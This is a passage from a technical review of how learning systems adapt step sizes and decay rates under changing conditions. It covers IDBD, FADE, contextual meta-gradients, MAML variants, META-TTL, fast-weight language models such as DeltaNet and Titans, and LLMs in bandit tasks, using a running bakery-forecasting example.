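A single adaptive step size shared by all weights is the simplest choice and has the fewest ways to fail, but it is a compromise because it has to be small enough for the most sensitive weight. In *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning*, Yao (2022) proves a limit on how fast such a method can converge on a fixed quadratic loss, even when the step size adapts. If the loss curves 100 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest, the method can remove at most about 4% of the remaining error per step.

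A learner with a separate step size for each weight can stop updating weights that carry no useful information. *TIDBD* (2018) extends this form of IDBD to temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method that corrects each prediction of future reward using later predictions. The paper argues for separate step sizes partly because they show which inputs matter.

Engineers can also divide a network into blocks of layers and give each block its own step size. The gain from this is less reliable in neural networks than in the linear tests. Sharifnassab and colleagues split an image classifier into six blocks. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, the versions with one and six adjustable step sizes both beat well-tuned fixed step sizes. On ImageNet, a much larger set, using several step sizes did no better than using one.

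When each weight has its own step size, the step sizes also need a joint upper bound, which IDBD lacks. Setting the factor in line 4 to zero protects the trace, but line 3 does not limit the weight update. In the 20-input problem, a step size of 0.2 is safe for five weights, but with that step size on all 20 weights, the average correction would be four times the error. A simple safeguard is to add up step size × input² over all the weights before each update and, if the total exceeds 1, divide all the step sizes by the total, so that the correction is never larger than the error.

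A lower bound on the step size helps a weight respond when its correct value starts to change after a long constant period. Suppose the step size has fallen to 0.0001 by then. The trace is proportional to the step size, so in the bakery example the rise on day 2 would be 0.00005 instead of 0.045, and the weight can take a very long time to recover. A lower bound of perhaps 0.001 would let it respond sooner, but every irrelevant weight would keep picking up a little noise.

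### Adapting how fast each weight forgets

A step size controls how strongly new data changes a weight. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ (the decay rate) at each update, so the effect of older data fades over about 1/λ updates. Engineers normally choose one decay rate for the whole network and keep it fixed.

*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) gives each weight its own decay rate and adapts it with the same kind of meta-gradient as IDBD. The method, FADE (Forgetting through Adaptive Decay), keeps a trace of how each weight would differ if its decay rate had been slightly higher. More decay usually brings a weight closer to zero, so the decay rate rises when the errors keep pushing the weight towards zero and falls when they keep pushing it away.

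They tested FADE on the 20-input flipping problem, which also gives a check on IDBD by a different group of researchers. The table shows each method's mean squared error over 200,000 observations, using the best settings they found. When noise of variance 1 is present, even perfect weights would leave a mean squared error of 1.

| Method | No noise | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.63 | 5.12 |
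| SGD with fixed decay | 2.73 | 4.09 |
| FADE | 1.65 | 3.04 |
| IDBD | 1.49 | 2.94 |
| IDBD with fixed decay | 1.30 | 2.72 |
| FADE and IDBD together | 1.25 | 2.65 |

FADE learned a decay rate of about 0.9 for the irrelevant weights, which removes most of their value at every update, and about 0.02 for the others, which gives them a memory of about 50 updates. Adapting both step sizes and decay rates gave the lowest error, but IDBD with a well-chosen fixed decay came close.

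The problem also suits decay unusually well, because decay pulls weights towards zero, which is the correct value for 15 of the weights and halfway between the two values of the other five. In the bakery, with sales measured in loaves from zero, a decay rate of 0.02 and a step size of 0.1 would make the forecast settle at about 167 when true demand is 200. The owner would have to measure sales from a typical level, as in the IDBD example, so that decay pulls the forecast towards that level instead of zero loaves.

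FADE's formulas assume that the prediction is linear in the weights. That holds for the last layer of a network but not for the layers before it, so Ramesh and colleagues applied FADE to the last layer only and trained the rest with an ordinary optimiser. In one test, a network had to imitate another network with 20 outputs. Six outputs never changed, seven changed every 500 steps and seven changed every 7,500 steps. FADE learned high decay rates for the fast outputs, intermediate ones for the slow outputs and low ones for the stable outputs. FADE with SGD had an error of 0.0073, compared with 0.0138 for AdamW, a version of Adam with fixed weight decay on all layers. SGD with a fixed decay rate on the last layer alone reached 0.0099, so more than half of the improvement over AdamW didn't require adapting the decay rate.

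The same effect was stronger in their image test. A network received five million images of handwritten characters from 47 classes, one at a time, and had to classify each before learning its label. Every 2,500 images, the experimenters shuffled all the labels. The characters' shapes stayed the same, so features in the earlier layers could stay useful, but the last layer had to learn the new labels. Average accuracy was 37% for AdamW, 61% for weight clipping (an earlier method that limits the size of the weights) and 80.7% for FADE with SGD.

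But SGD with a fixed decay rate on only the last layer reached 80.1%. Ramesh and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons seem to have overlooked this baseline. Its accuracy depends on the decay rate, ranging from 53% to 80% across four rates between 0.00001 and 0.01. Starting from the same four values, FADE with its largest meta step size stayed between 75% and 80%. On this test, then, FADE mainly makes up for a badly chosen decay rate.

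Adaptation helped a little more when 24 of the 47 classes kept their labels throughout, as one would expect if some weights should retain what they learned for longer than others. The best adaptive version reached 84.6% and the best fixed one 83.0%. An engineer facing similar label changes should probably still try a fixed decay rate on the last layer first, then see how much an adaptive one adds.

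FADE's meta step size can also be poorly chosen. With Adam as the main optimiser and a starting decay rate of 0.0001, accuracy in the full-shuffle test was 74% at a meta step size of 0.1 and 65% at 1. With SGD, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 53.5% when Ramesh and colleagues applied the same formulas to all layers, probably because the linear approximation breaks down in the hidden layers.

### Tests on larger networks

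The image network in the FADE experiments had only two hidden layers, with 300 and 150 units. Sharifnassab and colleagues tested MetaOptimize on a larger network, a language model with 15 million weights trained on short children's stories. MetaOptimize started with a step size far below the good range, raised it automatically, and beat every baseline except AdamW with a carefully tuned schedule. Compared with AdamW at a fixed step size, it took 13% more time per update on the stories and 44% more on ImageNet. But the data in these experiments did not shift, and the researchers left continual learning, the setting that motivates the method, to future work.

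*FlexGrad* (2026) used a more recent optimiser with adaptive step sizes to train a language model with a billion weights on about 20 billion tokens (pieces of text), and reached essentially the same loss as AdamW. On a model with 120 million weights, the optimiser also remained stable at step sizes that made AdamW diverge. This makes a badly chosen learning rate less harmful but doesn't remove the need to choose one, and *FlexGrad* still tuned the billion-weight model's learning rate by trying a grid of values. The training data were again a fixed collection of web text, so the results are little evidence of how quickly such a model would recover after a shift.

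## Learning from earlier shifts how to meet the next one

IDBD and MetaOptimize can find a good step size, but they don't store which step size suited which conditions. Suppose a step size of 0.1 works well for the bakery in quiet periods and 0.5 works better just after the office fills or empties. A plain meta-gradient method uses one step size for both situations and has to readjust it after every change, as slowly the tenth time as the first. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) describes such methods as almost memoryless, able to track a good setting but not to benefit from past experience.

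### Linking a setting to its situation

A contextual meta-gradient replaces the setting with a function of the learner's recent performance, and the outer loop adjusts the function instead of the setting. A minimal version for the bakery would be

log step size = a + b × surprise

where surprise is 1 on evenings when the day's error exceeds 25 loaves, and 0 otherwise. The outer loop learns a from all days, but only surprising days affect b, so b keeps its value through months of quiet trading.

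Suppose the learned values give a step size of 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.5 on surprising ones. When sales jump from 200 to 260, the estimate moves to 230, then 245, and then continues in small steps. Ignoring noise, it comes within 10 loaves of the new level after 6 days, compared with 18 days at a constant 0.1. The change-point rule described earlier also takes a large step after a surprising error, but it needs an assumed noise level and rate of change. The outer loop instead learns how to respond from earlier shifts, much as people seem to learn a rate for each environment.

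Luketina and colleagues tested this idea in reinforcement learning, using a small neural network as the function. An agent moved around a grid and picked up one of two coloured objects. One gave a reward of +1 and the other −1, and the rewards swapped every 100,000 steps. The agent had no memory, so it had to relearn its behaviour after each swap.

They adapted the strength of exploration, not the step size. For an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy along with estimates of future reward, this was the weight on a term that favours varied actions. An agent that has learned to choose the red object will rarely try the blue one, so it needs to explore more after a swap. The context was the average reward in each of the last ten batches of experience. A richer version also included value estimates and prediction errors.

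They also tested a Q(λ) agent, which estimates the value of each action and sometimes takes a random one. The outer loop adapted how often it did so. The table gives the average total return over ten runs of 10 million steps. The "bootstrapped" outer loop looks further ahead, adjusting the setting so that the policy more quickly reaches the point where further training would take it.

| Agent and method | No context | Reward context | Rich context |
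|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, fixed exploration | 1.24 | – | – |
| Actor-critic, plain meta-gradient | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Actor-critic, bootstrapped | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| Q(λ), fixed exploration | 0.58 | – | – |
| Q(λ), bootstrapped | 1.78 | 1.93 | – |

For the actor-critic agent, nearly all of the improvement came from context. The plain meta-gradient's gain of 0.05 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The exploration setting stayed almost constant without context, but with reward context it rose sharply after every swap, and the agent's rewards recovered sooner. A faster outer loop would probably not have closed this gap, because the best outer learning rate was never the highest one tested.

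The Q(λ) agent gained much more from adaptation, but most of its gain came without context. It updates every step instead of every 16 steps, which may let a plain meta-gradient keep up with each swap. Context therefore seems most useful when the outer loop is slow compared with the shifts.

To see what the network had learned, Luketina and colleagues gave it artificial reward histories. The network set exploration highest when rewards had been low throughout and lowest when they were rising. Its settings also differed between histories that rose, fell or stayed flat around the same average, so it was responding to the trend as well as the level. Adding more kinds of context mostly helped, except for statistics on which squares the agent had visited. These statistics have many dimensions and carry little information about performance, so the network probably overfitted to them.

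A second experiment replaced the swaps with entirely new grid worlds, one every 100,000 steps for 20 million steps. The Q(λ) agent's worlds came from a set of either 4 or 1,000. With 4 worlds, return rose from 14.77 with fixed exploration to 16.03 with rich context, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.4 or more. With 1,000 worlds, return rose from 12.03 to 13.63, while the meta-gradient without context did slightly worse than the fixed setting. A run visits only 200 worlds, so the agent rarely saw the same one twice in the larger set. It carried over a general response to falling rewards, which can help even in a new world. Luketina and colleagues suggest that with only 4 worlds, the agent had less to relearn and so less need to change its exploration.

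When the coloured objects swapped as often as every 25,000 steps, no meta-gradient method beat a well-chosen fixed setting, even with context. The outer loop also has its own settings, including a learning rate and the number of updates to differentiate through, and the published results use the best values found.

### Learning where to start

The best-known method for learning starting weights is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. For each training task, the inner loop computes

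task weights = starting weights − step size × gradient of the task's loss at the starting weights

The outer loop then measures the loss of these task weights on fresh data from the same task, averages it over a batch of tasks, and computes

new starting weights = starting weights − outer step size × gradient of the fresh loss with respect to the starting weights

The task weights depend on the starting weights, so the outer gradient has to pass back through the inner update. This requires second derivatives of the loss and makes training slow.

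With a single estimate, we can work out what the outer loop should find. Suppose that demand after a change averages 230 loaves across the training shops, with variance V, that daily noise has variance N, and that the forecaster sees one day of sales before its next prediction. The expected squared gap between its estimate and true demand is then

(1 − α)² × ((start − 230)² + V) + α² × N

The best starting value is 230, and the best step size α is V / (V + N). If the levels have a standard deviation of 30 loaves and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, then V is 900, N is 100, and the best α is 0.9. Basic MAML learns only the starting value, so the engineer has to choose α.

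Meta-SGD, also from 2017, learns a separate step size for every weight together with the starting weights. La-MAML, which Gupta, Yadav and Paull published in 2020, applied this idea to continual learning. For each batch of new data, it takes a few trial steps and then measures the loss on a mixture of new examples and stored old ones. It raises a weight's step size if the trial changes to that weight reduced the loss on the mixture, and lowers it if they increased the loss. Because the mixture includes old data, which IDBD's comparison does not, La-MAML also discourages steps that damage earlier learning.

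MAML tests the adapted weights on the task that supplied the data, but under continuing change the learner will use them on the next task. In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of consecutive tasks. The inner loop adapted to one task, and the outer loop measured the loss on the next. They jointly learned the starting weights and a separate step size for each of three inner updates.

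One test used a simulated six-legged robot in which two legs gradually lost all power over seven episodes. Twelve pairs of legs were used for training and the other three for testing. The meta-learned robot did worse than the others in the first episode because its starting weights did not make it walk well with healthy legs. By the sixth and seventh episodes, it moved much faster than the others. Continued training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did no better than leaving the weights unchanged, and sometimes did worse.

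In another test, simulated robots wrestled an opponent that improved every round. The opponent trained on 90 episodes for each new version of itself, but the robots saw only 3 episodes per round. Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared meta-learned updates with continued PPO training and with a recurrent network that adapts without changing its weights. Over the last 25 of 100 rounds, meta-learned updates had the highest win rate in eight of nine pairings of body types. But the win rates ranged from about 35% to 52%, and the margins of error often overlapped.

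### When the next shift is unlike the training shifts

The best step size in the bakery example depends on V, the variance of the levels in the training set. If demand at the training shops had varied by only 5 loaves around 230, the best step size would have been 0.2 instead of 0.9. A jump to 290 would then leave an error of 48 loaves after the first day. The forecaster would adapt slowly because it had been trained only on small differences in demand.

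Larger changes can also make training fail. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained a meta-learning wrestler against an opponent that took between 1 and 10 learning steps per training iteration. The wrestler reached non-negative rewards by the end of training only when the opponent took at most 4 steps. They tested this with one body type and a simple network without memory, so the limit of 4 probably doesn't apply to other setups. But adding harder shifts to the training set may not produce a learner that handles them.

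The amount of data per shift matters too. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues gave the wrestlers more than about 50 episodes per round, those trained with ordinary PPO learned to compete with their opponents, while those using meta-learned updates performed about as well as they had with 3 episodes. The meta-learned updates always took three steps from the same starting weights, so they couldn't make much use of the extra experience.

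Training on a wider range of shifts also has a drawback, because a step size that suits large shifts is too big for small ones. In the bakery, a step size of 0.9 suits levels that vary by 30 loaves and leaves a typical error of 9.5 loaves after one day. Where levels vary by only 5, the same step size leaves an error of 9.0 because it makes the estimate follow the noise, while a step size of 0.2 would leave 4.5. Using 0.2 where levels vary by 30 is worse still and leaves an error of 24.

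In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ajay, Gupta and colleagues train several adaptation policies instead of choosing one range of task shift in advance. The first policy trains on the original tasks, and each later one trains for a wider range of departures from them. A learned model of the tasks generates the unfamiliar ones, and each policy trains on the mix within its range that it handles worst. In deployment, the system tries the policies and uses those that have done well more and more often (Thompson sampling). The chosen policy then adapts to the task as usual. This selection method resembles AWE's choice among learners with different memory lengths.

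Ajay and colleagues prove that choosing among policies can reduce regret under shift, and report that the method works on simulated robots. The method assumes the shift falls within the widest range they prepared for. It also needs enough trials to find the right policy, which may take too long if conditions change again soon.

### Learning how an agent should revise its instructions

The more recent *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-loop design to agents built on language models, to improve how they learn from repeated attempts at a task. In the main experiments, all model weights stay frozen and only text changes, so there is no step size to adapt.

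An agent, called the actor, attempts a task several times, starting from the same state each time. After each attempt, a second model reads the record of all attempts so far and rewrites the actor's instructions. The second model follows a meta-prompt, a text that describes how to diagnose failures and what advice to give. Rewriting the actor's instructions is the inner loop, and improving the meta-prompt is the outer loop.

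Each round of the outer loop runs a full session on a training task with the current meta-prompt. A model then separates facts about that task from weaknesses in how the advice was written, and proposes a new meta-prompt. Both versions run on a set of validation tasks, and the new one replaces the old if its average score is higher. The session score gives later attempts more weight. With six attempts, the first counts for 1/21 of the total and the last for 6/21. Before averaging, Lou and colleagues divide each task's gain by how much scores on that task usually vary, so that one easily improved task can't dominate the average.

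They tested the method on text adventure games (Jericho), web browsing (WebArena-Lite) and customer service (τ²-bench). The actor was Gemini-3-Flash and the rewriting model was GPT-5. The table compares the learned meta-prompt with an unoptimised one in the same system and with the best of seven other methods, most of which also learn between attempts. A score of 1 means full marks on every attempt.

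| Test tasks | Unoptimised meta-prompt | Best other method | META-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.396 |
| New games | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
| New tasks on websites used in training | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| New websites | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Airline service, used in training | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Retail service, used in training | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
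| Telecom service, new | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

The learned meta-prompt scored 84% higher than the unoptimised one on the training games and 45% higher on new games. On websites, the gain was 22% for familiar sites and 6% for new ones. Some of the benefit was therefore specific to the training material, although the telecom result doesn't fit this pattern. The evidence on new games comes from only three games, and on one of them the best other method did almost as well.

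The learned meta-prompts are mostly general advice about learning. They tell the rewriting model to keep whatever has earned points, test one uncertain idea at a time, and check whether the actor followed the previous advice before blaming the advice. In a game the outer loop had never used, the actor's score rose from 10 to 25 over six attempts. Two wrong guesses about a puzzle did not lower its score, because the instructions always began with the commands that had already earned points.

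Lou and colleagues also tried GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, as the outer loop, with a smaller rewriting model. Its meta-prompt contained routes and solutions from a training game. GEPA scored 0.198 on new games, compared with 0.232 for their own outer loop. They suggest that GEPA transferred less well because it keeps prompts that suit individual tasks.

Another test compared META-TTL with a MAML-based method that updates the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. On new games, META-TTL averaged 0.201, the MAML version 0.157 and an agent that never adapted 0.094. But META-TTL had extra help from a second copy of the model, which rewrote instructions using a meta-prompt from the main experiment. The MAML version's results were also erratic, with the highest score of any method on one new game and zero on another.

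Finding a meta-prompt took 205 to 350 sessions and cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark. Lou and colleagues list three other recent systems, LaMer, MR-Search and LSE, that learn similar skills by changing a language model's weights with reinforcement learning. No META-TTL test changes the task mid-session, so the results concern learning a new task quickly and give only indirect evidence about recovery from a shift.

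### Choosing the training shifts and the horizon

Training should reproduce the conditions the learner will face in deployment. In *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023) built artificial streams to train an image classifier that would receive no labels after deployment. Each stream contained several kinds of images in sequence. In the inner loop, the network adapted to one unlabelled image at a time by learning to recognise how far it had been rotated. The outer loop then measured accuracy on new, labelled images of every kind in the stream and a few kinds that had not appeared. Testing on earlier kinds penalises forgetting, and testing on absent ones penalises adaptation that works only for the latest images. The method's advantage was largest, at over 3 percentage points of accuracy, when conditions changed often.

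For the bakery, a good training set would include sudden jumps, slow climbs and returns to old levels, along with long quiet periods and single days with a wedding order. Without the quiet periods and one-day orders, training would not teach the forecaster when to ignore a large error. The frequency of each kind of shift also matters, because the outer loop minimises an average. If half the training sequences contain a jump, the forecaster will learn to treat jumps as that common. The timing of the shifts should vary too, because otherwise a network that can count days may learn the date of the change instead of its signs.

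The owner should also keep some kinds of shift entirely out of training, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues did with pairs of legs and Lou and colleagues with games and websites. Testing only on new examples of familiar shifts would miss the kind of drop that META-TTL showed on new websites.

The outer-loop horizon is how far past a shift the outer loop counts losses. In the bakery example, with a start of 230, levels that vary by 30 loaves and noise of 10, suppose the forecaster must use one step size throughout. The best value is 0.9 if the outer loop counts only the error after the first day's data arrive, about 0.48 if it counts the average over 20 days, and about 0.26 over 100 days. An outer loop with a one-day horizon would choose 0.9 even if conditions lasted for weeks, and the forecaster would keep following noise long after it had caught up with the shift. Over 20 days, its typical error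 would be 9.1 loaves, compared with 6.9 for a step size of 0.48.

A sensible horizon is therefore about as long as conditions usually last. The choice of horizon matters less if the system learns a separate step size for each update, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues' did, because the early steps can be large and the later ones small. In this example, the best step sizes begin 0.90, 0.47, 0.32.

Long horizons are hard to optimize with gradients because the outer loop must differentiate through every update. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that training often diverged when each adaptation continued from the previous one, so they restarted from the same weights each time and looked only one task ahead. Luketina and colleagues differentiated through a limited number of recent updates and used the bootstrapped target to look further ahead. META-TTL avoids this problem by scoring whole sessions without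 gradients, but must run a full set of sessions to test each new meta-prompt.

When conditions last longer than the horizon, the learner needs a way to keep improving. The wrestling results suggest using the meta-learned updates for the first few episodes after a change and then switching to ordinary training. A related idea is to make the updates more flexible as data accumulate, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues left to future work.

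## Adaptation inside recurrent networks and language models

A forecaster trained with MAML still has to change its weights after every shift. A recurrent network can instead keep its weights fixed and store its estimate of demand in its internal state. Training determines how strongly each new input changes that state, and the strength of that change acts like a step size.

### How a fixed network can have a learning rate

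Suppose a tiny recurrent network for the bakery holds two numbers, an estimate of demand and a measure of recent surprise that runs from 0 to 1. Each evening it computes

gate = logistic(−2.2 + 2.2 × surprise)

new estimate = old estimate + gate × (actual sales − old estimate)

The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is 0.10 when surprise is 0, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.50 when it is 1. The second line is the bakery's update rule, but the estimate is now an activation. The network's weights, −2.2 and 2.2, never change, yet it takes small steps in quiet periods and large ones after a shift.

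Here the formula that makes the step size depend on surprise is fixed once training ends. A contextual meta-gradient also uses such a formula, but its outer loop keeps adjusting the formula while the system runs.

Real recurrent networks hold many more numbers in their state, and nobody designates one of them as the estimate. The LSTM, a standard type, has gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to add. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many related functions, giving it the previous correct answer as an extra input. The network could then learn new functions from the same family without changing its weights.

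### The volatile bandit

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) provided the first clear evidence that such a network adjusts its learning rate to its surroundings. The network played a two-armed bandit, repeatedly choosing between two options with unknown chances of a reward. One option paid out with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. In some episodes p jumped rarely, and in others often. The network could infer which kind of episode it was in only from the rewards.

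The player was a 48-unit LSTM that received its last choice, the resulting reward and the step number as inputs. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained its weights over many episodes. The researchers then froze the weights and reset the state at the start of each test episode.

They compared the LSTM with the Rescorla-Wagner rule from animal psychology, which applies the bakery's update rule to the value of the option the player chose. The LSTM had lower regret than this rule did at a learning rate of 0.5, the best fixed rate for this mix of episodes. It also beat two standard bandit algorithms, although one, Thompson sampling, assumed the same volatility in every episode.

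Wang and colleagues tested whether the LSTM was changing its learning rate by fitting a rate to its behaviour. For any candidate rate, the Rescorla-Wagner rule computes a value for each option from the rewards received so far, and those values give a probability for the next choice. The fitted rate is the one that makes the LSTM's actual choices most probable. The fit also estimated how reliably choices followed the higher value, and a lapse rate for choices unrelated to value.

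They fitted learning rates to the choices in blocks of ten episodes with the same volatility. A model whose learning rate could differ between blocks fit the choices better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and the fitted rates were higher in volatile blocks. When they ran the same analysis on a simulated learner with a constant rate of 0.5, letting the rate differ did not improve the fit, and the analysis recovered the constant rate. So volatile episodes by themselves did not raise the fitted rate.

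A fitted learning rate summarises how strongly outcomes affect later choices. Researchers can estimate one even if the network doesn't store a value for each option and no part of it represents a learning rate. The lapse term improved the fit to the LSTM's choices, which suggests that the LSTM did not follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule exactly.

It is also unclear whether the LSTM estimated volatility at all. It may have inferred how often conditions change and set its learning rate to match, or it may have reacted strongly to any surprising run of losses, as the change-point rule does with a fixed hazard rate. Volatile episodes contain more of those runs, so a single learning rate fitted to a whole block would be higher in both cases. One could test this by giving the network the same run of losses after a quiet history and after a volatile one.

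What the LSTM learned probably suits its training tasks better than others. In a related experiment with constant odds, training on linked options (where one gives a reward with probability p and the other with 1 − p) improved performance on other linked options but worsened it when the two were independent. This adaptation also disappears when the state is reset, so it cannot speed up later relearning the way weight updates can. Researchers have since looked for a similar arrangement in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice.

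### Fast weights and the delta rule

A state of 48 numbers can't hold many separate facts. Some language models therefore carry a larger memory, a matrix of fast weights. For each token, the model computes a key, which acts as an address, and a value to store there. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, describe the delta rule that one such model, DeltaNet, uses for writing. With β for the step size, it is

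new memory = old memory + β × (value − old memory × key) × transposed key

Multiplying the memory by a key gives the value currently stored under that key, so the bracketed term is the error in that value. If the key has length 1, β is the fraction of the error that the write corrects.

Suppose the bakery's memory is (200, 100) and the key for a Tuesday with a full office is (1, 0). The memory returns 200 for that key, but sales are 260. A Wednesday with a full office is a similar situation with the key (0.6, 0.8), for which the memory also returns 200.

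| | Before the write | After β = 0.2 | After β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | (200, 100) | (212, 100) | (248, 100) |
| Forecast for key (1, 0) | 200 | 212 | 248 |
| Forecast for key (0.6, 0.8) | 200 | 207.2 | 228.8 |

The larger β nearly replaces the old value, which is right if demand has changed but wrong if a wedding party bought the extra loaves. It also moves the forecast for the similar key by 28.8 loaves. The forecast for a key at right angles to the first, such as (0, 1), would not change.

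Unlike a running average, a delta-rule memory keeps a value until the model writes to a similar key. If the inputs show whether the office is full, the model can store the bakery's two levels of demand under different keys and has nothing to relearn when the staff return. Otherwise, both levels share a key and each overwrites the other.

DeltaNet computes a learning rate, β, for each token, using a small layer whose weights stay fixed after training. RWKV-7, a related language model, extends this update rule by giving each token a set of learning rates instead of one, and it uses different keys to remove old content and insert new content.

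The gates learn to keep whatever training rewards. Kim and Kothari point out that predicting the next word may give little reason to keep a fact that matters only thousands of words later. In their example, someone puts a key in a pantry and later moves it to a bedroom. A good memory must replace the first location with the second, then keep the second through many unrelated events. They trained several models further on simulated stories, with questions at least 4,096 tokens after the last relevant event. For DeltaNet, half the questions were about facts that had stayed the same and half about facts that had changed.

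Extra training on the stories with delayed questions raised DeltaNet's accuracy at finding a single fact in a long text to 83.5%, compared with 80.2% after extra training on the stories alone. On harder questions that could require combining facts, accuracy was 22.5% compared with 21.2%, a difference that could be chance. Another model, LaCT, gained 5.5 points on the harder questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, so the gains may have come from general practice at answering questions. The underlying problem, as in meta-learning, is that the outer loop's horizon is too short.

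### Titans and end-to-end test-time training

Titans, an architecture from Google researchers, replaces the matrix with a small neural network that learns while the model reads. At each token, the memory takes a gradient step to reduce its error in predicting the value from the key. That gradient serves as the measure of surprise, since it is large when the memory predicted badly. In simplified form, the update is

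update = momentum gate × previous update − surprise gate × gradient

new memory = (1 − forgetting gate) × old memory + update

With momentum, a surprising event continues to affect memory updates over the tokens that follow, which often contain the details worth storing. The forgetting gate works like the decay rate in FADE, but FADE adjusts its decay rates by meta-gradient during use. Titans computes all three gates from the current input, using layers fixed after training. It can therefore change its learning rate at every token, but only in ways it learned during training.

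*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler update. Its language model reads a text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After each batch, it takes an ordinary gradient step on its error in predicting the next token, with a step size η that does not depend on the input. Attention to the latest 8,000 tokens covers text that the weights have not yet been updated on.

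Training prepares the starting weights much as MAML does, except that each task is a text and the outer loop reduces the average loss over these steps. In a small demonstration without attention, test-time updates barely helped a model with ordinary starting weights, but with meta-learned starting weights the model predicted almost as well as one that could attend to the whole text.

The updates change only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network, because updating other types of layer too made training unstable. Each updated block also contains a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from the original training. The 3-billion-weight model's loss improved as much with longer contexts as a full-attention model's did, and the model ran 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention one at 128,000 tokens. These results concern prediction on long texts, so they are weak evidence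 of how fast the model recovers when conditions change abruptly.

| System | Fixed before use | Changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile-bandit LSTM | All weights | Activations, and so the effective learning rate |
| DeltaNet | Layers that compute keys, values and β | β at each token, and the memory matrix |
| Titans | Layers that compute the three gates | All three gates, and the memory network |
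| End-to-end test-time training | Learned starting weights and a constant η | Some MLP weights, but not η |

Even with a constant η, the size of the weight update varies from batch to batch. Text that the model predicts badly usually produces larger gradients, so an unfamiliar passage tends to change the weights more than a familiar one. But random text also produces large gradients, and the model has no separate gate that could learn to block the resulting updates.

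### When everything looks surprising

A model can also use surprise to decide which tokens to store exactly. A March 2026 paper proposed this for SR-TTT, a language model with 15.8 million weights and a fast-weight memory, and reported large gains in recall. Its author has since withdrawn the result. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) explains that an indexing error had let the models copy an answer already present in their input. With this error, a model scored 100% even when the text never contained the information it needed.

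The corrected tests hid an eight-digit number in a long text made of children's stories. SR-TTT stored a token when the fast weights' error on it was above roughly the 95th percentile of recent errors. When the number appeared a tenth of the way through the text, the model had stored at most 1% of its digits by the time of the question. When the number appeared halfway through, the model had stored between 49% and 66% of its digits at the two longer text lengths.

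The difference comes from what Swamynathan calls burn-in. At the start of a text, the fast weights have not yet adapted, so ordinary words produce errors as large as those for the digits. The digits stand out only after the memory has learned to predict ordinary words.

If surprise set the step size, high surprise at the start would do no harm, because early steps should be large anyway, as in a Kalman filter. But a gate that stores only the most surprising 5% of tokens works only if some tokens are more surprising than others.

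Fixing the gate would not have been enough to make SR-TTT work. When Swamynathan forced the model to store every digit, it still never reproduced the full number and got individual digits right at most 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. All these results come from one small model and one training seed. Swamynathan suspects that Titans has the same early bias but did not test this. Titans doesn't keep a fixed share of tokens, and its learned gates might partly compensate for the bias.

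Training the surprise detector in advance avoids burn-in. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) takes this approach with an image classifier that learned 1,000 classes in 50 stages. The detector told familiar classes from new ones almost perfectly in separate tests. In a single run, storing only surprising images for later rehearsal halved the number stored but left accuracy on the oldest classes about the same, at 84.2% compared with 83.7% when the system stored everything.

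### Language models in gambling, bandit and reversal tasks

Large language models can also learn from earlier choices and outcomes listed in their prompts. It is harder to establish whether they change how fast they learn when conditions become more volatile, partly because researchers use "learning rate" to mean different things.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, the models drew 80 times from four decks of cards with different long-run payoffs. All five scored higher than the human participants, and all had higher fitted learning rates, between 0.86 and 0.99 compared with 0.71 for people. That sounds like faster adaptation, but the fitted formula is

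new value of a deck = A × old value + latest outcome, if the player chose that deck

The "learning rate" A multiplies the old value, so a high A means slow forgetting. After ten rounds, an outcome keeps about 3% of its original influence for people, 21% for GPT-4o and 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Slow forgetting suits this task because the decks never change.

Their card-sorting task did include changes, because the rule for matching cards (by colour, shape or number) switched after the player gave eight correct answers in a row. Four of the models outscored people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The fitted formula for this task contains a real step size, the share of attention that moves to other rules after a mistake. It averaged 0.95 or more for every model and 0.92 for people.

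So the same models forgot slowly when the payoffs were noisy but stable, and updated almost completely when the feedback was clear and the rule kept changing, as a learner that sets its own learning rate should. However, the instructions for the card task stated that the rule would change and that errors meant it was time to adjust. The models may have followed those instructions without inferring volatility from the outcomes.

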